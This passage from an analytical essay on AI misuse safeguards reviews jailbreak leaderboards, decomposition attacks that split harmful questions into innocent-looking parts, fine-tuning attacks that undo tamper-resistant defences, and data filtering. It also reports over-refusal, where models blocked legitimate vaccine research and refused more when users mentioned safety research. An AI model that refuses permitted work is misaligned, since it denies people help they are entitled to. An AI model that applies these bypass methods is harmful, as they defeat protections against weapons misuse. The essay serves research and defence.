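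A provider can close this route by not offering fine-tuning for its best models. The attacker then has to look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards without changing the parameters. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated what that would cost. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tested 1,500 attacks made by combining known tricks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

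To save money, the team first tried every attack on a few requests and dropped the attacks that did badly. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field. The threshold is high because one lucky answer is of little use to a criminal, who needs a method he can reuse for many questions.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
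|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

If a share p of the attacks works and each costs c to test, a random search will cost about c/p on average before it succeeds. If none of the tested attacks works, the data can only set an upper limit on p and therefore a lower limit on the cost. The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is such a lower limit, so the true cost could be far higher.

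So a small budget was more than enough for two of the leading models but, for this kind of attack, not enough for the other two. The result also varied with the type of harm. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than the older model.

The strong models could be less robust than they look. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can work especially well against robust targets. Their automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had checked. For the weak models, the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and nobody tested whether the harmful answers were accurate.

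In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reports that expert testers had still broken every system they tried as of December 2025, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Seven hours of a specialist's work is within reach of an organised group but probably not of most petty criminals. The progress seems to have come from work on defences. More capable models were barely harder to break, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

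### Which safeguards held

All four models in FAR.AI's comparison were closed, and the testers reached them through the developers' own services. They attacked each service as a whole, so their results can't show how much of the protection came from refusal training and how much from the developer's filters and monitors.

Some indirect evidence comes from Timm and colleagues, who attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They mention the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, which screen requests and answers, and the several layers that OpenAI added to one of its products that July. Such classifiers are provider-level safeguards. They probably account for much of these results, although no published test of these models has removed them to check.

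Claude's and GPT's results do not refute what Narayanan and colleagues wrote about refusal training, because their analysis excluded separate filters. The results do weaken the practical conclusion that defence must move to the attacker's targets, because a provider may be able to stop some attackers earlier. Hosting a model isn't enough to do this, since Google and SpaceXAI also ran their models on their own services, where they could have added the same layers.

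FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom Claude refuses may try Grok instead, so the safety of the whole market depends on its weakest capable model. If the weaker models can do what he needs, he still gets help for under $300, much as the removal argument predicts. But a provider can repair a hosted model for everyone at once, which nobody can do for the altered copies of Llama. FAR.AI says that a known defence exists for every weakness it found, and that other developers already use these defences.

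### What refusal training is still good for

Narayanan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback with making chatbots fit to sell, and they never said that developers should stop training models to refuse. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it tended to repeat offensive stereotypes unprompted. Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days of release because it produced biased nonsense, just weeks before ChatGPT succeeded. People can still provoke a trained chatbot into such output, but they have to do it on purpose.

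The authors also think refusals work against casual misuse. Their example is a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Because he uses an ordinary chatbot, the company can also restrict the settings he may change, scan for known attacks and ban his account. No single defense has to be perfect, and refusals make the others more effective.

They compare this to the moderation of social media, where one failure usually does little damage and staff can deal with offenders afterwards. They make an exception for models with access to personal data. An attacker might send an email containing hidden instructions that cause an assistant to leak its owner's messages, and one such failure can do lasting damage. They consider it "extremely dubious" to treat model alignment as the main defence for such products.

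The assumption that ordinary people lack the time and expertise to run an altered model has held up worse than the rest of this argument. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person but had become much easier for the average person. According to the head of Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Refusals may still stop a teenager who opens the chatbot already on his phone, but the download figures don't show how many others look for a model that won't refuse.

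## The argument that a model cannot see the context of use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much misuse would remain possible even if nobody could strip out a model's refusals, because the model would have no way to recognise the misuse. They dispute the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which they consider so common among AI researchers that hardly anyone states it. In their view, this assumption underlies developers' spending on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before release, and the search for a threshold of training computation above which governments should step in. Policymakers had mostly settled on 10²⁶ operations, which the essay calls arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the assumption survives because it suits everyone. If it were true, a company could work out for certain whether a model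 was safe enough to release.

### The steps and the examples

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on facts outside the output, such as who will use it and what they will combine it with.
2. Someone with bad intentions can use the model without revealing those facts.
3. A model without the facts cannot reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones, so it will help some attackers and refuse some innocent people.
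4. Defences against misuse must therefore be mainly in places where the facts are available.

Phishing is the clearest example, because a fraudster and an honest manager can send a model exactly the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. They conclude that a model can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would also rule out harmless uses such as marketing.

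In their bioweapon example, they argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. They say a model could help with those parts, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

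The claim about information has become less plausible. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study in which leading models showed more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how of laboratory work, than 94% of expert virologists. This suggests that models offer more than a search engine would, though a test score doesn't show that a beginner could do the work with a model's help. The evidence is kinder to the claim about ordinary-looking questions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) reports that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of knowledge relevant to misuse, which suggests that such questions look like ordinary science when asked one at a time.

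Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could be used for harmful disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist can ask the model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing himself.

The fraud example is stronger than the bioterrorism one, because a fraudster never has to ask for anything an honest person wouldn't, while a bioterrorist may eventually need an answer that very few innocent people want. "To be sure" is also a very demanding standard. A safeguard that stopped most bioterrorists and inconvenienced few biologists would still be worth having.

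### What the authors recommended

Narayanan and Kapoor drew four recommendations from this argument. They wanted defences against misuse to be mainly outside models, and they wanted anyone judging a release to ask how much risk it adds to what already exists. They also wanted to change the purpose of red teaming and who leads it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testers should find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, rather than ask whether a model can be misused, since the answer to that is "always yes". If AI could automate a whole attack on a company, from gathering information on social media to hiding the traces, defenders would need to know early. For disinformation, testers might build a bot that can hold a long, persuasive conversation about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that building such things is ethically awkward, but point out that computer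 security experts have long faced the same problem and have generally concluded that attack tools are less dangerous when everyone has them than when only attackers do.

They doubt that developers would do this work well. A developer who finds that its model gives out dangerous information can train the model to refuse and so avoid bad press. But if it builds the most powerful hacking system it can and the system works, it has found a danger it can't remove and must admit to releasing the model knowingly, so it would be better off not finding out. They therefore prefer outside testers, though these can have interests of their own. They write that, until shortly before the essay, much of the evidence on biological risk came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

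They also criticise OpenAI's study of biological threats, which compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. They think the comparison improved on earlier work, but the study covered only a few hours of searching for information. A real attacker would also need a laboratory, equipment and materials.

These recommendations still leave many reasons to examine models. Much of what someone learns by testing whether a model can automate a cyberattack will hold wherever people use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that such a result can settle whether the model is safe.

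### Misuse that breaches no safeguard

This argument concerns misuse that occurs while every safeguard works as its developer intended, and it does not rely on the fine-tuning experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside jailbreaks, which they think developers may be able to fix. They also set aside prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because it works by violating the model's safety properties.

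McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures, such as a stuck valve, and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption became harder to defend as cars gained autonomous functions, so engineers now also ask whether the intended function is safe in surroundings they can only partly predict. Similarly, a search for failures would not reveal a problem in a model that writes a phishing email for a fraudster.

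Qi and colleagues' test could not have measured this problem, because it counted correct refusals, and refusing a request that gives no sign of harm is not correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not always distinguished the two arguments. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes training models to refuse misuse as extremely brittle and calls this limitation inherent and unlikely to be fixable. For refusals that fail under fine-tuning, that is a prediction about engineering, and it may turn out to be wrong. The model's lack of information about the user's purpose is more plausibly an inherent limit, because changing the parameters would not supply that information.

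### A million requests

A filter that refuses requests without knowing their purpose can refuse far more innocent requests than malicious ones. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious requests, lets 10 through and refuses 9,999 innocent ones. The filter is right about 99% of all requests, but because malicious requests are so rare, fewer than one in a hundred of its refusals is correct.

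Those refusals may still be worthwhile. Let π be the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious requests that the filter stops, and *f* the share of innocent requests that it refuses. Let H be the harm prevented by stopping one malicious request and C the cost of refusing one innocent request. The filter does more good than harm when

*t* π H > *f* (1 − π) C

With the numbers above, H must be more than about 111 times C. The table shows rounded totals for three invented pairs of values.

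| Invented case | H | C | Harm prevented | Cost of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | $10 | $0.50 | $900 | $5,000 |
| Dangerous biology, refusals fall mostly on students | $100,000 | $50 | $9 million | $500,000 |
| Dangerous biology, refusals fall mostly on vaccine researchers | $100,000 | $1,000 | $9 million | $10 million |

The $100,000 could stand for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs a billion dollars. The same filter is a waste in the first case, clearly worth having in the second and slightly harmful in the third. Its worth depends heavily on both the severity of the harm and the work that the refused people were trying to do.

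H is the harm a refusal prevents, which may be much less than the harm the attacker intends. If half of the refused attackers get the same help from another model, H falls by half. Attackers can also rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but a filter that evaluates each request separately does nothing to discourage another try.

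The example also assumes a more accurate filter than the phishing case allows. A filter that reads only the text must treat identical texts alike, so *t* equals *f* when malicious and innocent requests match word for word. To stop 90% of the malicious requests, the filter would have to refuse 90% of the innocent ones, or 899,910 requests. H would then have to exceed 9,999 times C. Better training can reduce wrong refusals only where the two kinds of request differ in a way the filter can detect.

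Filters already in use can wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of innocent requests. Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which would still mean about 5,000 wrong refusals per million innocent requests.

### When it makes sense to refuse everyone

The essay's exceptions fit the same rule. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it important to train models to refuse requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A model needs no further context to refuse these requests, and refusing them disadvantages no innocent user. They also exempt copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that people who favour regulating models similarly argue that the most efficient time to prevent an output that is harmful in itself is during the model's development. The report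 nonetheless finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of that approach compelling.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally used intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that the model doesn't have information about whether the subject consented. Such images now illustrate the rule, because a model can refuse the nonconsensual ones only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this blanket refusal is worthwhile, and many developers have chosen it. In the notation of the example, *t* and *f* are both 1, as they would be if a model refused to write any email, but people lose much less when a model won't produce intimate images.

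This correction concedes that developers can sometimes prevent misuse within the model, even though it lacks the context, if they are willing to refuse everyone. The same note says that they can try to enforce the refusal in the model, "at least for closed models". That qualification makes fragility relevant again. Where refusing everyone is worth the burden on honest users, it matters whether people can train the refusal out, because if they can, determined users will avoid the burden while honest users still bear it.

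Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with "AI safety is sometimes a model property". He argued that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements that rule out either the model or its surroundings are unhelpful.

O'Keefe's objection counts more against the essay's title than against its text, which allows exceptions. But Narayanan and Kapoor present their exceptions as a short list, and O'Keefe is right that the choice should depend on the particular harm. This matters most for biology, which they group with phishing because most of the questions look ordinary. If the possible harm is large enough and the refused questions are few enough, biology belongs with intimate images instead.

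Developers can also try to keep a model from having a dangerous ability at all, so that they need not rely on it to refuse. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposed argument that a model is safe because it could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that were true of some model, its safety in that respect would be a property of the model. But like a blanket refusal, removing the ability would deny it to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat such hard limits as a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and on people's preferences. It recommends combining controls on the training data, the model and the system around it, since each fails in its own way when used alone. It also lists two unsolved problems: the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes, and a model may be able to combine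 harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the context argument is weaker outside misuse. They do apply it to students who cheat, because a model lacks the context to identify a task as homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They also accept that it makes sense to study models to understand the harm people suffer when they rely on wrong answers. A model that pursued harmful goals of its own would be even further from their examples, because their argument requires a person who withholds the facts that would reveal the harm, and there might be no such person.

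### Supplying the missing context

A model can't rely on users' explanations of who they are and what they want, because a fraudster can type the same explanation as anyone else. Honest explanations can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which four Anthropic and Google models received 100 harmless paraphrasing tasks three times over. Adding the phrase about safety research made some of the models refuse more often.

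A model could judge a user's intentions better if it had wide access to their personal information. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such access would reduce safety because it violates basic principles of computer security. It would also give an attacker who took control of the model far more to steal.

Wybitul, of ETH Zurich, proposes that providers get information about the context of use from someone other than the user. He starts from questions in what he calls the grey zone, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask this, and current safeguards judge them mainly by what they type. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the provider would decide what proof users need for each one. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge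 might stay open to everyone. An identity check costing less than $2 per user might unlock material of moderate risk, and riskier material might require an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. The system would classify each answer while the model was producing it and refuse users who lacked the right proof. In doubtful cases, it could let the answer through and keep a more detailed log.

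Honest users can only gain from this arrangement where a provider already refuses a question, because they can prove who they are or accept the refusal as before. In the hypothetical case of the vaccine researchers, wrong refusals cost about $10 million and the filter prevented $9 million of harm. If certified researchers sent four-fifths of the wrongly refused requests, the cost of wrong refusals would fall to about $2 million, plus the cost of the checks. The filter would then be worth having, as long as attackers couldn't get certificates too.

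*When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a first-hand account, suggests how such refusals can hinder legitimate research. The researcher was trying to choose representative sequences of Lassa virus from strains circulating in Nigeria, as a step towards a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help, so the researcher went to DeepSeek, which gave much more. An attacker could presumably have done the same, in which case the refusals delayed honest work and did little to prevent misuse. A certificate might have helped, but Wybitul warns that some countries don't offer suitable ones and that legitimate researchers there could lose access.

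Asking users for proof before answering questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, since it burdens people who currently have no trouble. Using data on how people use Claude, Wybitul estimates that a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. Attackers could then no longer get past the safeguards just by asking a series of ordinary-looking questions. The small share of requests affected is good evidence that biology differs from email, where a similar rule would affect a large share of what people do with a chatbot.

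Nobody had tested the scheme when Wybitul proposed it, and it depends on software that can sort answers into the right categories. It would also link people's real names to their questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. The provider would learn more about who is asking than about why. A fraudster with a valid passport would pass the identity check, although having his name in the log might deter him.

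All of this verification would happen outside the model, in a service that somebody runs. If it works, it would show that the context can be made available, but it would also support the view that safety depends on more than the model.

### Judging accounts instead of requests

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about monitoring how an account behaves over time, since its history reveals more than any one request. Analysts can also take their time, while a filter has to work immediately. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

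Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and that attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other people. One such request doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's, from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999, which is still far too low to act on. If each further request were independent evidence, it would double the odds again, and after 14 requests the account would more likely than not be an attacker's. In practice the evidence builds up more slowly, because a virologist who asks one question about viruses will probably ask many.

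Attackers spread their work across multiple requests. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, in an attack that caused one death and seven injuries. He had reportedly used ChatGPT, but his questions included ordinary ones, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In another case, people applying for remote jobs under false identities had a model write cover letters and answer interview questions. The provider could detect the fraud only by comparing many sequences of requests.

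To measure how well this works, the researchers needed questions that an attacker couldn't answer with a weaker, unguarded model. They had GPT-4.1 generate 4,800 harmful multiple-choice questions. They kept those on which several capable models agreed about the answer, Claude refused to help and weak models usually failed. Only 50 biology questions survived, along with some on cybersecurity. The team then measured what it calls misuse uplift,

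Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of questions that an attacker gets right with the guarded model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone.

Splitting each question into innocent-looking parts worked well, especially against the models that refused most. GPT-5, the newest model tested, answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. None of the ordinary jailbreaks raised this above 18.7%, but splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3.0% to 46.0%. These figures exaggerate how much the attacker gained, because refusals count as wrong while guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right. The test is also small, and the team relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking. Even so, the GPT-5 result is the best experimental support for the context argument so far, because a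 model that had become quite resistant to jailbreaks still helped when each request looked harmless.

Brown and colleagues next tried to detect the split-up requests. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard filter that judged each request separately had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

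To test the defence that tracks users, the team kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a detector assess them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small detector, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger one. Keeping past requests therefore adds little unless the detector is good enough to recognise a pattern in them. The task was harder than telling attackers apart from users asking about everyday topics, because the innocent requests came from another set of questions about hazardous subjects.

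An AUC of 0.86 is encouraging, but it isn't enough to work out how many innocent users a provider would wrongly block. That number depends on how rare attackers are, as it does for single requests. False alarms rose significantly for every detector when attackers hid their harmful requests among many harmless ones. False alarms matter less if a human analyst reviews each flagged account before anyone loses access, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer, but these reviews take time.

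Whether a provider can act in time depends on the harm. Suspending a fraudster after the first complaint still protects his later targets, but tracing a mass killer after an attack is too late to save the people he killed. Brown and colleagues therefore count a defence as successful only if it flags the attacker before he can finish the task. They also assume that the provider can link all of a user's requests to one person. An attacker can try to prevent this by switching accounts, but identity checks like those Wybitul proposes would make that harder.

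## Whether safeguards can be made to survive fine-tuning

Account monitoring and identity checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, so any safeguard in that case has to be in the model's parameters. Since the 2023 experiments, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning better than refusal training does.

Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would weaken the removal argument for models released with them, but would not affect the context argument. They would help most where developers want to refuse everyone, as many do with intimate images, because they could extend that refusal from closed models to open ones. They would also make mistaken refusals harder to undo. If an open model refuses a vaccine researcher's questions, she can now train the refusals away, but a safeguard that stopped a terrorist from doing this would also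 stop her.

### Which attacker a safeguard has to withstand

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can at most make the work burdensome. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker's data, computing budget and knowledge. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare specifying these limits to how safes are rated. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

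The idea can be written as a formula. Let θ stand for the released parameters and S for a model's score on a test of dangerous ability. Let A be the set of all changes to the parameters that an attacker with a given dataset, budget and level of skill could make. The worst case is

W(θ) = max over a in A of S(a(θ))

where a(θ) is the model after change a. The safeguard withstands this attacker if W stays below a chosen limit. Testers can try only some of the changes in A, so the highest score they find is a lower bound on W. One successful attack refutes a claim of resistance, while any number of failed attacks leaves it open.

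### A retest of two defences

One approach is to train the model to resist later changes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. They first suppressed the model's knowledge of a subject such as bioweapons by pushing its internal representations of relevant text towards random values. They then simulated attackers who fine-tune the model, and adjusted the parameters so that those attacks would fail. In outline, the training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

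E(θ) + λ × (average of S(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks)

Here E is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ sets the weight given to resistance. The average covers only attacks the developer thought to simulate, but a real attacker can choose any attack in A.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of examples. RepNoise, developed by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, also pushes a model's representations of harmful material towards noise. They reported that a protected copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

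In December 2024, four of the researchers who ran the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, including Qi, Mittal and Henderson, released the results of retesting both defences with colleagues at Princeton and Google. They used the developers' published protected models and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers said the models could withstand.

Repeating the same attacks was enough to break both defences. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run came out the same. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three versions of the attack, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

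The TAR defence was tested with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Guessing scores 25%. In the original report, two attacks left the model at about that level and another raised it to about 45%. Over five repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the defence was applied. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were not errors, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the most successful copy of the model.

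The attacks were also more reliable with widely used public training software than with the developers' own programs. Minor changes to the settings made one attack on TAR, which had sometimes failed, work consistently. Testers could draw out knowledge that remained in the first version of TAR without retraining it. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

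Tamirisa and colleagues' summary of their results also made TAR look stronger. Their main figure averaged all 28 attacks, but only two of these used a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that their own results showed largely broke the defence. To use invented figures, if 26 attacks left the model at 25% and those two raised it to 65%, the average would be just under 28%, which looks like guessing, even though an attacker who chose either of the two would get 65%.

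The retest also suggests that RepNoise and TAR hid harmful knowledge but left it in the model's parameters. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated data cannot bring it back. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its answers to harmful questions. Training the TAR model on text about general biology, knowledge that TAR was designed to preserve, largely restored its score on WMDP-Bio.

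None of this proves that the approach can't work. The testers accept that such defences may hinder some attackers, and that a safeguard that survived only ordinary customisation would still be progress. Such a safeguard would be enough for the school-software firm that weakens its tutor's refusals by accident.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If hidden knowledge is so easy to recover, a developer could try to keep the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from some models' training data.

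They first built a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

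The researchers had to repair WMDP-Bio before they could rely on it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that didn't show the model the list of options, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

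The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the documents it had used to build the list. The attack used about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The team reports that the filtered models withstood it more than ten times better than models protected by later training. They also passed the check that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly restored knowledge of biological threats in models with a rival defence, but not in the filtered models.

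Ten thousand steps is far more than the five that were enough against Llama in 2023, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Material with real instructions for weapons would presumably be harder to assemble, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

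An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to these models, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from doing so. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the summary.

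O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues point out that experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field. The same may be true of language models, though they knew of no direct tests in large ones. If so, a model that never learned a subject would be poor at researching it even with access to the literature, and filtering would keep some of its value.

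The provider of a closed model could use this weakness to its advantage by leaving dangerous material out of the model and attaching it as a reference source only for users it trusts. It could decide who gets access using the identity checks and certificates Wybitul proposes.

The experiment's 6.9-billion-parameter models are very different from the models that worry policymakers. They were less capable than other open models of their size, and the team did not train them to act as chatbots. A larger model may learn more from whatever a filter misses. The tests covered factual knowledge related to weapons, which is only part of what someone would need to make one.

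### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best against abilities that depend on precise facts found in a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why it works for threat-related biology but not for toxic language. Other teams had found that removing toxic or harmful text from the data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A model does not need rare facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Developers therefore still have to teach refusal in later training, even when they have filtered the data.

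Hacking presents a different problem because an attacker looking for a flaw in a program and a programmer fixing one both have to read the code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong. Removing all the training data that teaches this skill would also remove much of what makes a model useful for programming. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the useful one.

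Some indirect evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. After the model was trained on hacking exercises, most of its remaining failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. If general skills like these limit a model, it will get better at hacking as it gets better at long tasks of any sort. That improvement would not come from documents about hacking, so filtering them out of the training data would do little to prevent it.

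Filtering works better for biology, but its success still depends on how thoroughly the developer does it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Once they had removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. *Deep Ignorance* used a much stricter filter, which may explain why its results were different, since gpt-oss could still learn from about half of those datasets. The comparison with o4-mini is rough because the two models also differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues say precise comparisons between filtering efforts are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they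 removed.

### The evidence by 2026

Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that in tests by outside teams, even methods designed to resist tampering withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) also reports that simple methods can defeat current defences.

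The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers risk management much more broadly and concludes that current techniques are "improving but insufficient". For open-weight models, the evidence largely supports the removal argument's premise when the safeguard is refusal training or an attempt to suppress knowledge the model has already learned. The main exception is filtering, which has made one kind of knowledge considerably harder to restore in small models, although the people who built the filter ran those tests.

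### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make refusals survive fine-tuning can still measure what the model would do without them. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer assumes that fine-tuning can remove refusals and estimates W, the highest score a specified attacker could reach on dangerous tasks.

Wallace and colleagues ran such a test on gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't train a model of this quality from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that it could keep its scores on a standard science test. They then trained it for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking, using 264 exercises from security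 competitions.

The biology results show that a refusal rate is a poor measure of ability. One test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The altered version still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had created training data for that skill.

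OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available, when both could browse the web.

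The hacking results changed much less. The original model had never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training raised its scores by no more than the margin of error. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. These results are for the models of August 2025, and a more capable model would need its own test.

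The study probably underestimates W. Its training data were small and lacked some skills, its tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the filtered biology data with further pre-training. On the other hand, the researchers did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so the comparison may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

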